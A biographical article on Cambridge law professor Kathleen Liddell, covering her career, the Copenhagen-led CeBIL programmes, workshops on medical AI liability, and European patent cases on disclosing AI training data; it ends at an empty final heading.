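# Kathleen Liddell: Cambridge professor of intellectual property and medical law

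## Education, legal practice and posts at Cambridge

Kathleen (Kathy) Liddell is Professor of Intellectual Property and Medical Law at the University of Cambridge and founding director of the Centre for Law, Medicine and Life Sciences in its Faculty of Law. Her field is biomedical innovation law, which covers the rules on patents, data, product approval and liability that shape how medical discoveries become treatments. For most of her career she wrote about genes, human tissue, clinical trials and drugs. More recently she has worked on medical AI, meaning software, usually built by machine learning, that helps to diagnose, predict or treat illness.

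Liddell came to AI through her work on patents. Cambridge Reproduction's profile *Professor Kathleen Liddell* dates from her years as a Senior Lecturer and lists works up to 2018, with a few chapters due in 2019. At that time she belonged to an international collaboration on intellectual property in five areas of medicine. Four were familiar to patent lawyers: new uses for known drugs, antibiotics, biologics (drugs made in living cells) and rare diseases. The fifth was precision medicine based on machine learning, in which software finds patterns in patients' data that help doctors fit a treatment to the person. All five raise much the same legal problem. Somebody has to pay for the long process of turning a discovery into a usable treatment, and a patent may or may not be the right way to reward them.

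Two of her staff profiles, written some years apart, also show the change. The older one, the University of Cambridge's *Dr Kathleen Liddell*, lists no work newer than 2015. It includes patent law, tort law (the law of civil wrongs) and the EU's Clinical Trials Directive among the laws she studies, and does not mention AI. The current profile, the University of Cambridge Faculty of Law's *Professor Kathleen Liddell*, has nearly the same sentence, but "artificial intelligence regulation" replaces tort law and the directive. She still studies tort law, since the page lists medical negligence among her subjects elsewhere.

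### Degrees, doctorate and early legal work

Liddell took degrees in science and law at the University of Melbourne, then a master's in bioethics at Monash University, also in Melbourne, and then a doctorate in law at Oxford. *Election, appointments, reappointments, and grants of title* (2005), a notice in the university's official gazette, the Cambridge University Reporter, lists all four qualifications. Only the doctorate has a date on her Cambridge pages. She submitted her thesis, *Biolaw and Deliberative Democracy: Regulating Human Genetic Technology in a Morally Pluralist Society*, in 2003.

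Embryo research illustrates the problem in that title. People who believe that a human embryo has the moral standing of a person want the law to forbid research that destroys one. Others see an embryo a few days old as a cluster of cells, and think a ban harms sick people for the sake of someone else's creed. More facts about embryos will not settle the matter, and a legislature cannot both license and prohibit the same experiment. The question for lawyers is then what could make a law legitimate to citizens who still think it wrong. Deliberative democracy is one family of answers. Its supporters hold that a law gets its authority from public reasoning, in which each side must offer reasons the other could take seriously, and not from a vote alone.

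Two decades later, Liddell worked on a similar problem. Scientists can now use stem cells, without egg or sperm, to grow structures that resemble early human embryos, and British law had no specific rules for them. Liddell took part in a working group of scientists, lawyers, ethicists, funders and regulators, led by the Cambridge Reproduction network. In June 2024 the group published a code of practice, the UK's first guidelines for making and using these structures, according to the Centre for Law, Medicine and Life Sciences' *Annual Report 2023-2024*.

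She has also worked as a lawyer in private practice and in the legal service of a health department. The Centre for Science and Policy's *Professor Kathy Liddell* describes the government job as civil service. None of her Cambridge profiles names the firm, the department or the country, or gives dates. The older university profile puts both jobs before her academic career, so they probably fall before 2003. The University of Cambridge Faculty of Law says this work gave her a solid grasp of "commercial realities and needs" and experience of legal policymaking. Staff profiles are a kind of self-description, but she has since done more policy work, contributing to reports for national health departments, national ethics commissions and the European Commission.

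### From lecturer to professor

Liddell joined the Cambridge law faculty in 2003. Her title for the first two years is unclear. On 1 October 2005, the university appointed her to a tenured post as University Lecturer, "until the retiring age", according to the Cambridge University Reporter.

She had become a Senior Lecturer by the autumn of 2014, when the Cambridge University Reporter's *Officers Number* (2014) listed her among those in law, but the exact date of her promotion was not found. She became Reader in Intellectual Property and Medical Law on 1 October 2020, according to the Cambridge University Reporter's *Senior Academic Promotions, 1 October 2020 exercise* (2020). A Reader then ranked just below a professor. In the Centre for Law, Medicine and Life Sciences' *LML Senior Academic Promotions* (2020), Liddell said the recognition also belonged to the Centre, its research teams and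 her collaborators in other disciplines.

When Cambridge renamed its academic ranks on 1 October 2021, Readers could become Professors (Grade 11) or keep their old titles (University of Cambridge Human Resources Division, 2021). Liddell's choice is not on public record, but she evidently accepted the new title, because the university was already calling her Professor when it announced her promotion to the higher grade in July 2024. *Academic Career Pathways (Research & Teaching) and (Teaching & Scholarship) 2024 exercises* (2024), a notice in the Cambridge University Reporter, records her promotion to Professor of Intellectual Property and Medical Law at Grade 12 from 1 October 2024. The chair is personal to her. The General Board, which oversees teaching and research at Cambridge, proposed it "for one tenure" in a report in the Cambridge University Reporter in June 2024.

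University web pages have not kept up with these changes, and the name Herchel Smith causes particular confusion. The Faculty's current profile calls her the "Herschel Smith Professor", while the Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Law calls her a professor at the top of its page and the "Herschel Smith Reader" a few lines down. The Centre for Science and Policy and Cambridge Public Health both use "Herchel Smith Reader". Herchel is the correct spelling; Smith was a chemist and a benefactor of the university. Neither of her promotion notices, from 2020 and 2024, includes his name in her title. Her colleague Lionel Bently is the professor of intellectual property law whose title does include it, in brackets at the end, on his page at the Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Law. The safest title to use for her is the one in the gazette, which omits Smith's name.

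At Cambridge, Liddell has taught intellectual property to undergraduates and master's students, a seminar on the law and ethics of medicine, a master's course on law, medicine and the life sciences, and research methods to doctoral students. She has also taught tort law in small groups at Downing College. She is a Senior Fellow at Melbourne, where she teaches an intensive master's course called Law and Emerging Health Technologies.

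### The Centre for Law, Medicine and Life Sciences

The Centre opened in 2015. The University of Cambridge Faculty of Law (2015) described it as "recently established" in an advertisement for a research fellowship there, with a closing date of 1 May. That October, the Vice-Chancellor, Leszek Borysiewicz, singled it out in his annual speech as an example of partnership (Centre for Law, Medicine and Life Sciences, 2015).

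The partnership was with the University of Hong Kong. Two donors, the Hatton Trust and the WYNG Foundation, funded a five-year lectureship in the Faculty, a three-year research fellowship at Trinity Hall (a Cambridge college) and two PhD studentships, according to the University of Cambridge's *Researching into medical law and ethics*. The University of Cambridge Faculty of Law added that the funding would enable it to set up the Centre. Neither page includes the amount. The connection with Hong Kong has continued, and in December 2023 Liddell spoke at a conference there on patent disclosure for emerging medical technologies.

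The Centre for Law, Medicine and Life Sciences has a wider remit than Liddell's own. Its questions, as listed in *The Centre*, include informed consent, privacy, the rationing of care and who should be liable for medical wrongs. It recruits specialists in family law, competition law and human rights as well as medical lawyers. Patents received particular attention from the beginning, though. In its 2015 notice, the Faculty called intellectual property in medical innovation a major focus and advertised a fellowship for a project on it, with genomic medicine as the case study. Liddell led the project from 2015 to 2018. The Philomathia Foundation, which funds research on human values and distributive justice, paid for the fellow.

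As director, Liddell worked with colleagues in autumn 2015 to win support for workshops on how genomics firms make money from their discoveries, the legal risks of transplanting organs in less than ideal condition, the sharing of large collections of biological samples, and public health policies such as plain tobacco packaging. According to Cambridge Public Health, she worked on the legal and ethical side of ventilator shortages, mass testing of students and contact tracing by smartphone app during the COVID-19 pandemic.

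By 2023–24 the Centre for Law, Medicine and Life Sciences had grown. Its members ran the master's course, supervised doctoral students, hosted visiting scholars and held a public lecture for more than 200 guests. They also published over 40 works that year, and Liddell was an author of only some of these. The Centre began a second five-year grant from the Novo Nordisk Foundation, for Inter-CeBIL, the programme led from Copenhagen. Liddell runs the Centre with its deputy director, the medical lawyer Jeffrey Skopek, and Mateo Aboy is its director of research in technology and law.

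### Patents and liability in plain words

A patent is a right to stop other people from making, using or selling an invention, normally for up to twenty years from the date of the application. The invention has to be new and inventive, and the applicant has to publish how it works. A patent does not give its owner permission to sell the invention, so a patented drug or diagnostic device generally still needs a regulator's approval.

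Patents in medicine are meant to attract investment. The Faculty's 2015 notice gives an example from genetics. Scientists may know that a genetic variant is associated with a disease, but developing a test that doctors can rely on for an individual patient takes considerable further research. A company may not fund that research if rivals can immediately copy the result. A patent can prevent this, but it also lets its owner charge a high price or stop other laboratories from improving the test. A main theme of Liddell's research is how far patents help or hinder the development of discoveries into affordable treatments.

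Sufficiency of disclosure is the rule that a patent must explain an invention well enough for a skilled person to carry it out. American law covers much of the same ground under the name "enablement". The skilled person is a hypothetical competent worker who has the common knowledge of the field but is not inventive. This person may need to run some routine tests, but should not have to start a research project. A chemist who claims a new molecule can meet the rule by setting out its structure and the steps for making it.

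The rule is harder to apply to trained software. A company might patent a program that finds early eye disease in photographs of the retina. How well the program works depends on the photographs it was trained on, how doctors labelled them, and perhaps millions of numerical settings produced by the training. If the patent describes only a general type of neural network, an engineer could follow it faithfully and still build a program that misses the disease. Requiring the company to disclose the photographs too would conflict with patients' privacy and the company's wish to keep its data secret.

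Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A patient who sues must show that the doctor or hospital owed her a duty of care, fell below the proper standard and so caused her injury. English courts generally judge diagnosis and treatment by the Bolam test, named after a 1957 case, which asks whether a responsible body of doctors would accept what was done, provided that their opinion is logically defensible. The standard can therefore change as medical practice changes. For example, a radiologist who overrides a correct warning from a program might avoid liability while few of her colleagues use such programs, but might be found negligent once nearly all of them do.

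Under product liability, the producer pays for harm that a defective product causes, however careful the firm was. The patient still has to prove that the product was less safe than people generally have a right to expect, and that this defect caused the injury, which may be hard with a program whose workings nobody can trace. The UK rules are in the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which Parliament wrote with physical goods in mind, and it is uncertain whether they cover software on its own. A 2024 EU directive removes that doubt for member states by treating software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

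## The Copenhagen-led programmes and the workshops on medical AI

Since 2018 Liddell has done much of her collaborative research within two programmes run from the University of Copenhagen. Timo Minssen, a law professor there, leads both, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish philanthropy, funds them. Liddell led Cambridge's part of the first, CeBIL, and she and Mateo Aboy jointly lead Cambridge's part of the second, Inter-CeBIL. Both programmes included AI from the outset, but Cambridge's main job in CeBIL was to study old drugs.

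### CeBIL, 2018 to 2023

Minssen founded the Center for Advanced Studies in Biomedical Innovation Law (CeBIL) in Copenhagen's law faculty. A five-year programme of the same name began on 1 January 2018. It started from the complaint that few truly new drugs win approval despite great advances in science, and its researchers wanted to find out how far the law was to blame. The budget was DKK 35 million, or about £4 million, according to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *New research programme will contribute to improving the legal frameworks*.

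The main partners, besides Copenhagen's lawyers and some of its economists, were Harvard's law and medical schools, the University of Michigan and Liddell's Centre. They divided the work into five studies, one for each area of medicine listed on Liddell's older profile, from antibiotics to precision medicine based on machine learning. A sixth study drew the results together.

In each area there was some reason to doubt that ordinary patents work as intended. A company with a patent on an antibiotic makes money by selling a lot of it, while doctors want to hold a new antibiotic in reserve to keep bacteria from becoming resistant. Companies that make biologics keep much of their technical knowledge secret, and the researchers asked whether the industry might invent more if companies shared it.

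The AI study examined what CeBIL called "black-box" personalised medicine, in which a program predicts what will help a particular patient but nobody can fully explain how it reached that prediction. The researchers planned to compare Europe with the United States. They wanted to know whether patent law and recent court decisions were hindering such programs, and whether prizes, or a period of market protection granted by a regulator, would work better than patents. They also asked how much control patients should have over the use of their data. Cambridge was not responsible for this study.

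Cambridge took on the study of new uses for existing drugs. Liddell was its principal investigator, John Liddicoat was its senior research associate, and Jeffrey Skopek, the Centre's deputy director, was a co-investigator. If a company shows that an old blood-pressure drug whose patent has expired also slows a form of dementia, it can patent the new use in Europe. But other firms already sell cheap copies of the drug for blood pressure, and pharmacists often don't know which illness a prescription is for, so many dementia patients will get the cheap copies too. A company that expects this may never pay for trials of the new use.

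Liddell's team investigated whether this gap in incentives was real, how large it was and what the law could do about it. They also asked whether the law should refuse patents on new uses altogether, according to the Centre for Law, Medicine and Life Sciences' *Collaborative Research Program in Biomedical Innovation Law (CeBIL)*. Critics accuse drug companies of using such patents to extend a monopoly on an old product, which they call evergreening. The question was sensitive because the research's funder, the Novo Nordisk Foundation, controls the drug company Novo Nordisk. Minssen describes the research as "scientifically independent".

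When the programme began, the Centre announced that Liddell would also contribute to the sixth study. In 2022–23, the programme's last year, she and Aboy worked on it, focusing on patent mapping (counting and classifying patents to see what effect a legal rule has in practice) and the transfer of personal data between countries. Aboy has expertise in engineering as well as patent law. He had been studying genomic patents with Liddell and Liddicoat before CeBIL began.

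### Inter-CeBIL, 2023 to 2028

The second programme runs from October 2023 to September 2028. The foundation granted it up to DKK 50 million, about £5.8 million. Four institutions share the money: Copenhagen, Liddell's Centre, the Petrie-Flom Center for health law at Harvard, and the Technical University of Denmark, which was new to the group.

The Centre for Law, Medicine and Life Sciences' *Annual Report* (2023) lists the £5.8 million first among the Centre's achievements for the year. It mentions the collaborators at Harvard and Copenhagen, but a reader could still easily mistake the whole sum for Cambridge's own. The report also gives the total as "over" DKK 50 million, while the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Research programme at the University of Copenhagen* gives it as "up to" DKK 50 million. The foundation's wording is safer because it is the funder. Neither the Centre nor the foundation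 has announced how much goes to each partner.

AI has a larger place in this programme than in the last. The programme has three main subjects: advanced medical computing, which includes AI and quantum technologies; pandemics and antimicrobial resistance; and sustainable innovation. Minssen wants the new programme to have more practical effects, so the partners plan to propose industry standards, draft model contracts and take part in public hearings as well as publish research. One of CeBIL's stated aims is to avoid "over-regulation" that would hold back useful products and make Europe less competitive, while making sure that legislation deals with the crucial risks.

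Minssen holds the grant as principal investigator and led the programme's development. Liddell and Aboy gave Copenhagen strategic advice and, according to the Centre, were "deeply involved" in the application. Copenhagen lists both as core partners. Liddell co-leads the Cambridge contribution, but neither Copenhagen nor the foundation describes her as a co-leader of the whole programme.

Aboy has a more specific role than Liddell in the Copenhagen programme's work on AI. CeBIL's *Collaboration* describes Liddell's contribution as expertise in patents and in the regulation of medicine and new medical technologies. It links Aboy to the programme's Study 1, with a focus on medical devices, AI and quantum computing. Glenn Cohen, a law professor at Harvard, works on medical ethics and big data, and Ole Lund, at the Technical University of Denmark, provides the expertise in machine learning. Two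 earlier colleagues remain as research fellows: Nicholson Price, a law professor at Michigan, and Liddicoat, who has moved to King's College London.

Liddell's own plans included AI. In the Centre for Law, Medicine and Life Sciences' announcement of the grant, she said that Cambridge looked forward to developing its work on "regulation and legal incentives for advanced computing and AI in medicine". She mentioned drug repurposing and antimicrobial resistance in the same sentence. She did not mention liability. She had already worked for years on legal incentives, in the form of patents.

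### The workshop of September 2018

Liability for medical AI had been on the partners' agenda since CeBIL's first year. The PHG Foundation, a health policy think tank at the University of Cambridge, was then working out which laws apply to algorithms in healthcare. After a workshop on data protection and medical devices, it held a second with CeBIL and Liddell's Centre, on intellectual property and liability, at Emmanuel College, Cambridge, on 6 September 2018. According to *Regulating algorithms in healthcare* (Ordish, 2018), CeBIL and its funder paid a significant part of the cost.

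The first half covered intellectual property. Aboy compared European and American law on whether algorithms are patentable. The leading American case is *Alice v CLS Bank*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2014 that running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make it patentable. Aboy concluded that some algorithms can still be patentable, depending on the process they use and whether it has a further technical effect. Enrico Bonadio, of City University in London, spoke about open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse. He started a heated debate by suggesting that secret, proprietary software might be increasingly unethical in a health system that ought to welcome outside scrutiny.

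Liddell then ran the panel, which consisted of Aboy, Bonadio, Minssen and two practising lawyers. According to the Centre for Law, Medicine and Life Sciences, she asked them to identify the policy problems, judge how big they were, and only then consider what to do. Her repurposing study began similarly, with the question of whether there was a gap in incentives. The panel and audience left with more questions than answers, including whether patent law in this field is merely uncertain or rests on the wrong principles, and whether more open-source software would be good even if it could be achieved.

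Skopek introduced Cohen and Price, who spoke on liability. Cohen set out several ways to compensate patients harmed by an algorithm, and drew a parallel with vaccine compensation schemes, in which a fund pays people injured by a vaccine without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless. A similar fund for medical AI would spare patients from having to trace an error through a program that nobody fully understands. It would also give developers and hospitals less reason to be careful, unless their payments into the fund depended on their safety records.

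Price argued that medical negligence law, which Americans call malpractice law, usually adapts badly to new technology, and he asked how it might affect the incentives to bring algorithms into practice. Under the English Bolam test, for instance, a doctor who is among the first to rely on a new program, even a good one, takes a legal risk. Alison Hall of the PHG Foundation ran the panel that followed. Its members were a former official of the US Food and Drug Administration, a Microsoft researcher and a solicitor.

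The next day many of the same people met at Christ's College for CeBIL's first annual symposium, on black-box precision medicine. The advance list of speakers in CeBIL's *Precision Medicine, Artificial Intelligence and the Law* (2018) includes Minssen, Aboy, Liddicoat, Cohen and Price. The list was not final and does not include Liddell, although her Centre was one of the two hosts.

Within the Centre, Skopek took up liability for AI as a research project. Shortly before the workshop, the Wellcome Trust, a large British funder of medical research, had given him a grant for the project, "Liability for Harms Caused by the Use of AI in Healthcare". A research associate, Jennifer Anderson, joined him on it in October 2019.

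### The conference and workshop of 2024

Liddell spoke at the annual WYNG-Hatton conference in Cambridge on 18 April 2024, which that year was about the regulation of AI, data and digital health. The conference is named after the Centre's founding donors and brings together specialists in medical law and ethics from Hong Kong, Cambridge and McGill University in Montreal. No title or summary of her talk has been found. The evening before, her colleague Skopek had responded to a public lecture by the bioethicist Eric Meslin on why there are so many overlapping guidelines for AI in health. At the conference, Julia Powles, an affiliate of the Centre, argued that "data" is too vague an idea to build regulation on, and that lawyers should look at what companies actually extract from people and do with it.

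*Reflections and key questions on data and AI for health* (Redrup Hill and Brigden, 2024) lists questions raised at the conference, including whether anyone can own data, whether children need special protection, and whether medical tools based on AI really differ from older ones. It does not say who raised each question, so Liddell may or may not have raised the last one, though it fits her years of work applying old law to new medicine.

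The workshop on 29 November 2024 was closer to the subject of the 2018 meeting. The Centre and the PHG Foundation organised it at Hughes Hall, a Cambridge college, as part of Inter-CeBIL. Its title was "Governance and Liability of Medical AI", and it had four topics, according to the Centre for Law, Medicine and Life Sciences:

- the rules for medical devices, including diagnostic tests
- the EU's AI Act and what it means for those devices
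- the liability of developers, healthcare professionals and the organisations that deploy AI, under the law of negligence and product liability
- data protection law, as it applies to the personal data that developers use to train medical AI and that the programs then process

All four can apply to a single product, such as a program that looks for tumours in scans. Its maker must satisfy the medical device regulator and, if it sells the program in the EU, comply with the AI Act. It also needs a lawful basis for using patients' scans to train the program. If the program misses a tumour, the patient may want to sue the maker, the hospital or the radiologist. Different authorities enforce these laws, and a maker could comply with one and still break another.

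Skopek gave a presentation on liability that day. The published accounts do not list Liddell as a speaker. She directs one of the two organisations that convened the meeting, which was part of the Cambridge work she and Aboy lead, but it is unclear how much of the planning she did herself.

The organisers published little about what the participants concluded. Redrup Hill, Reich and Hearing (2025), writing for the PHG Foundation the following April in *First do no harm*, said that the discussion had produced many insights and some pressing questions, but did not describe them. They promised a briefing note, which may never have appeared. A web search did not find one, and the Centre's news headlines up to September 2026 do not include one. *First do no harm* does give the PHG Foundation's own position, that governments should learn how existing laws work in practice before adding new ones.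 By April 2025, the EU had abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive.

### Who should be liable

Liddell has made no known statement on who should be liable for harm from medical AI. The records of these programmes and meetings are good evidence of whom she worked with and which questions they thought worth discussing, but they reveal little about her opinions, because someone who chairs a panel or directs a centre need not agree with the speakers. Attributing Cohen's compensation schemes or Price's criticism of malpractice law to her would be a mistake. Her published work closest to this question seems to be a 2023 article on negligence in diagnosis, which she wrote with Skopek and three others.

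English law had no special liability rule for medical AI as of July 2026. That year the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that explains how existing law applies to new technology, issued a statement on harm caused by AI. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the Bolam test remains central, and an NHS trust is unlikely to escape its duty to patients by blaming a defective program. The hardest case is when a doctor reasonably trusts a program that turns out to be wrong. The doctor can argue that she was not negligent, and the patient may also have no product liability claim against the maker, because software on its own may not count as a product. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, was planning a public consultation on that last point.

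## Published research, from gene patents to medical AI

Liddell has published most of her recent research in teams, and Mateo Aboy is her most regular co-author on patents. Starting with gene patents, they have often taken a court ruling or policy that lawyers already have strong opinions about and tried to find out what difference it made.

### Gene patents and old drugs

Two US Supreme Court decisions unsettled the genetic testing business. In *Mayo v Prometheus* (2012), the Court struck down patents on adjusting a drug's dose according to the levels of its by-products in a patient's blood. It held that the link between those levels and the right dose was a law of nature, which cannot be patented. In *Myriad* (2013), which concerned genes that affect the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, it held that isolating natural DNA from the body did not make it patentable. Companies could still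 patent cDNA, a laboratory-made copy of a gene without the parts that do not code for protein.

Lawyers disagreed about how the *Myriad* ruling would affect genetic testing. Aboy, Liddell, John Liddicoat and Cristina Crespo looked for its effects in patent records, beginning with "Myriad's impact on gene patents" (2016) in *Nature Biotechnology*. In patent mapping, researchers compare the claims (the numbered sentences that define what the owner controls) in patents from before and after a ruling. Reading claims takes longer than counting patents, but a count alone can mislead. A lawyer who can no longer claim isolated DNA may claim a test kit or an altered molecule instead, so the number of patents stays the same while their content changes. In the title of a 2018 paper, the team asked whether *Myriad* had been a "surgical strike" on isolated DNA or had wider effects.

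Liddicoat, Liddell and Aboy interviewed people who develop molecular tests in the United States and Europe to learn why firms dropped tests before filing anything, which patent records cannot show. They published the results in 2020 as "The effects of Myriad and Mayo on molecular-test development". The people who agree to such interviews may not be typical, and a firm that wanted a patent has an interest in saying that losing it did harm.

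Aboy extended patent mapping to medical AI without Liddell. In 2023, he, Nicholson Price and S. Raker found that inventors were patenting medical machine learning heavily despite doubts about whether it was eligible. The Centre for Law, Medicine and Life Sciences says the result suggests that patents are an important incentive in the field. Heavy filing shows that companies want patents, but a count cannot establish that patents are an important incentive, because companies might have written the same programs without them. Liddell is a co-author of a similar map for cancer diagnostics, which the Centre's *Annual Report 2024-2025* lists as forthcoming.

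Her study of old drugs also led to "How many drugs are repositioned each year in Europe?" (2025), by Liddicoat, Ashleigh Hamidzadeh, Liddell and Aboy. The number of repositioned (or repurposed) drugs matters to the argument over incentives, because the case for rewarding companies more is weaker if they already bring many new uses to market. But no count can include the trials that nobody ran, which are the subject of that argument. A count of official approvals would also miss the many cases in which doctors prescribe a drug for a use that no regulator has approved.

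Liddell used interviews again for "The frontiers of medical negligence and diagnosis" (2023), written with Jeffrey Skopek, Annie Mackley, I. Le Gallez and Zoë Fritz. The Bolam test for medical negligence is awkward to apply to diagnosis, because responsible doctors can reasonably prefer different treatments, but whether a pathologist's slide shows cancer is a question of fact. In *Muller v King's College Hospital* (2017), an English judge applied the test to a missed skin cancer while doubting that it suited such cases. More of these cases will arise from the use of programs that read slides and scans.

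### Health data

The pandemic gave Liddell a quick test of data protection law. In spring 2020, Apple and Google were building a system to warn people who had been near someone with COVID-19. Phones would exchange random codes over Bluetooth and store them. Users who tested positive could release their own codes, and other phones would check for a match without revealing to the authorities who had met whom.

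Laura Bradford, Aboy and Liddell examined the plan for contact tracing apps in "COVID-19 contact tracing apps: a stress test for privacy, the GDPR, and data protection regimes" (2020). They argued that the breadth of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, would help such a project, though many people assumed it would get in the way. The GDPR applies to almost anyone who handles personal data, and it sets out principles, such as collecting no more than the task requires, that engineers can follow when designing something new. The main US health privacy law covers hospitals, insurers and their contractors, so the maker of an app may fall outside it, and a legislature would struggle to fill that gap during an emergency. Because the paper was a legal analysis of a system that had barely started, it could not show whether people would trust the apps or whether the apps would slow the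 disease.

Liddell was also one of five editors of *The Law and Ethics of Data Sharing in Health Sciences* (2024). According to the Centre for Law, Medicine and Life Sciences, the other four wrote its opening chapter, so the book is better evidence of her interest in the subject than of her opinions on it. In 2025 she, Aboy and two others commented on an EU court ruling about cross-border telemedicine.

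Health data and patents meet in medical AI, since companies train the programs on patients' records.

### The blood-pressure case

Cardiac output is the amount of blood the heart pumps in a minute. Doctors can measure it with a catheter, but ARC Seibersdorf, an Austrian research company, wanted to estimate it from the pressure in an outer artery, such as the one at the wrist. Because the pulse changes shape as it travels to that artery, a device must first work out the pressure in the aorta, the large artery that leaves the heart, and then calculate the output from that. The company applied for a European patent on using a neural network for the first step.

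The European Patent Office (EPO) refused the application as obvious, and the company appealed. One of the EPO's Boards of Appeal, which work much like courts, dismissed the appeal on 12 May 2020 in *T 0161/18 (Äquivalenter Aortendruck/ARC SEIBERSDORF)*. The EPO had never granted a patent, though some accounts describe the case as a patent that failed.

The board raised its own new objection that the application did not disclose enough. The company had said only that the training data should cover a broad range of patients of different ages, sexes, builds and states of health. It had not said which input data were suitable, or supplied even one data set that would solve the problem. A skilled person therefore could not repeat the training, and so could not carry out the invention.

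The missing details also weakened the company's case on inventive step, the rule that an invention must not be obvious. An earlier patent document already described calculating central pressure from outer pressure, so the only new element was the neural network. The company said its network was precise and needed little computing power, which would allow a handheld device. The board gave it no credit for this, because every neural network gets its weights (the numerical settings that determine its output) by learning, and the application did not explain how this one had been adapted to blood pressure. The only remaining difference was the choice of a neural network over another kind of calculation, and researchers had already published a network for this purpose in 2001.

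The decision is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, because the company did not answer the board's objections and gave up its hearing. The patent firm Maucher Jenkins points out in *The misunderstood classic* that the board could have dismissed the appeal for obviousness alone. The firm also thinks the board was too strict. The application did describe the training data as pairs of outer and aortic pressure readings, and engineers had known for years how to train a network of that type. The company got its patent in the United States, where the examiner did not cite the 2001 paper and saw no problem with disclosure.

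### What an AI patent has to disclose

Liddell's main publication on AI patents, *The sufficiency of disclosure of AI inventions* (2024), starts from this case. It is about how much of the training data or training process an applicant must disclose. Liddell is the last of four authors, after Aboy, Aparajita Lath and Timo Minssen. Nothing published shows who wrote which part.

They treat training data as an integral part of an AI system, because the system is only a generic model before training. Two companies could start with the same network, train one copy on pressure readings and the other on photographs of the retina, and end up with products that share only their architecture. A description that leaves out the training may therefore leave out most of the invention.

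Aboy and colleagues also observe that AI can solve problems in so many fields that the idea of using it is often obvious. This helps to explain why ARC Seibersdorf lost on both grounds. If using a network is obvious, the applicant has to find an inventive part elsewhere, often in the training, so a company that keeps its training secret may be withholding the only part it could have patented.

The authors then asked whether applicants must always disclose the data, or at least one suitable data set, and what else might satisfy the rule. They examined four later decisions and the EPO's guidelines for examiners, updated in March 2024. Under the guidelines, if the invention works only because the training data have particular characteristics, the applicant must disclose those characteristics unless a skilled person could work them out without undue burden. The applicant generally does not have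 to disclose the data set itself. ARC Seibersdorf might have met this standard by describing how many patients it needed, how to record the two pressures at the same moment, how to clean the readings, and how well the network then performed on new patients.

Other lawyers have suggested similar approaches. Hagel, in *T 0161/18 brings to the fore the requirement of disclosing training data*, compares disclosing training data to disclosing source code. Applicants once printed their source code, but later they needed only to describe the program in enough detail for a programmer to write it. He would let applicants describe how to select and process the data rather than disclose the data itself. This protects patients' privacy, but it helps a rival only if the rival can get comparable data, which a small firm without a hospital partner often cannot.

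Mondaq's *Training data in patent specifications* describes a more ambitious idea, which is to deposit private data sets with an official body. Inventors have deposited biological material this way since 1980 under the Budapest Treaty, because a written description may not be enough to reproduce a strain of bacteria. Medical records would be much harder to release than bacteria because the patients in them have rights. These proposals come from practising lawyers, and there is no evidence that Liddell supports either.

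### The later cases

The other decisions that the four authors analysed had similar outcomes. The one closest to medicine, T 1191/19 from May 2022, concerned using machine learning to plan therapy for individual patients. According to Managing IP's *Shedding light on the black box*, the applicant gave no examples of training data, no minimum number of patients and no sample values for the model's main settings. The board called the application an invitation to a research programme. It also held that applying a known kind of machine learning to a known task was not inventive, so the applicant lost on both grounds, as ARC Seibersdorf had.

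In the other three cases, T 1539/20, T 0606/21 and T 1526/20, the boards refused applications for insufficient disclosure between November 2022 and March 2023. The US office granted a patent on the counterpart of each, according to Law360. Including the blood-pressure case, four inventions succeeded in the United States but failed in Europe. This is a small sample, and lawyers tend to write about cases in which the two systems disagree. Still, a company that drafts one application for both markets would be wise to write it for Europe, because European law forbids filling a gap with new technical content after the filing date.

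The EPO's boards of appeal have not said how much disclosure is enough. In a dispute over software that uses pictures of a waste pit to judge what the rubbish contains, the patent's opponent relied on two earlier decisions. According to CMS's *Brevity versus giving away the crown jewels*, the boards had declined in both to set general criteria for machine learning. In October 2024, two months after the article by Liddell and her colleagues, the EPO published a decision upholding the revocation of a patent on estimating wear in the lining of vessels for molten metal. Reddie & Grose's *More guidance from EPO on sufficiency requirements for AI patent applications* (2024) draws some informal rules from that decision but warns that the decision is not definitive.

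Patent lawyers disagree about how much has changed in practice. Hagel expected T 0161/18 to be a milestone. Maucher Jenkins writes that the much stricter approach he foresaw does not seem to have arrived. But Reddie & Grose's *EPO examiners now raising insufficiency objections to AI inventions* reports that examiners are making this objection to real applications, following the boards and the new guidelines. Both firms may be right, if examiners object more often but applicants can usually answer the objections.

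The paper's last question was whether applicants in fact disclose details of their training and models, which is a question for patent mapping. In the same year, Aboy, Price, Raker and Liddell published "The sufficiency of disclosure of medical artificial intelligence patents" in *Nature Biotechnology*. The Centre for Law, Medicine and Life Sciences lists the article among its members' works for 2023–24.

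### Evidence that arrives after filing

In May 2026, Katarina Foss-Solbrekk (Copenhagen), Aboy and Minssen published a related article on whether a company may patent a drug first and prove that it works later. The article could easily be mistaken for Liddell's because the Centre for Law, Medicine and Life Sciences (LML) announced it in a headline as the work of "LML members".

In 2023, the EPO's highest board ruled in G 2/21 that an applicant may use later evidence to show that an invention is not obvious, provided that the effect it proves falls within what the original application taught. In *Balancing Disclosure and Protection*, Foss-Solbrekk, Aboy and Minssen argue that the ruling sets two different standards. For a new compound, the EPO now in effect presumes that the claimed effect is plausible unless someone raises well-founded doubts. For a new use of a known drug, the application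 itself must contain some evidence, though this can come from a laboratory test rather than a clinical trial.

The authors see why the standard for patenting new uses is strict, since a company could otherwise claim an old drug for every conceivable disease and wait to see which guess proved right. But a patent on a compound covers all its uses, so the company that discloses less can end up with more protection. They suggest that a similar standard for both kinds of patent might be fairer.

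Their main example is the blood thinner apixaban, which had sales of $20.7 billion in 2024. The original patent application contained no test data for the drug. English courts struck the patent down, while courts in Norway, Sweden, Spain, the Netherlands and Switzerland upheld it, and a Danish court thought it probably valid.

The ruling could matter for AI too. Maucher Jenkins suggests that ARC Seibersdorf could now try to prove with later evidence that its network was accurate. That evidence would help answer an obviousness objection, but it would not fill a gap in the training instructions, which the application had to contain from the start.

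### Inventors and AI

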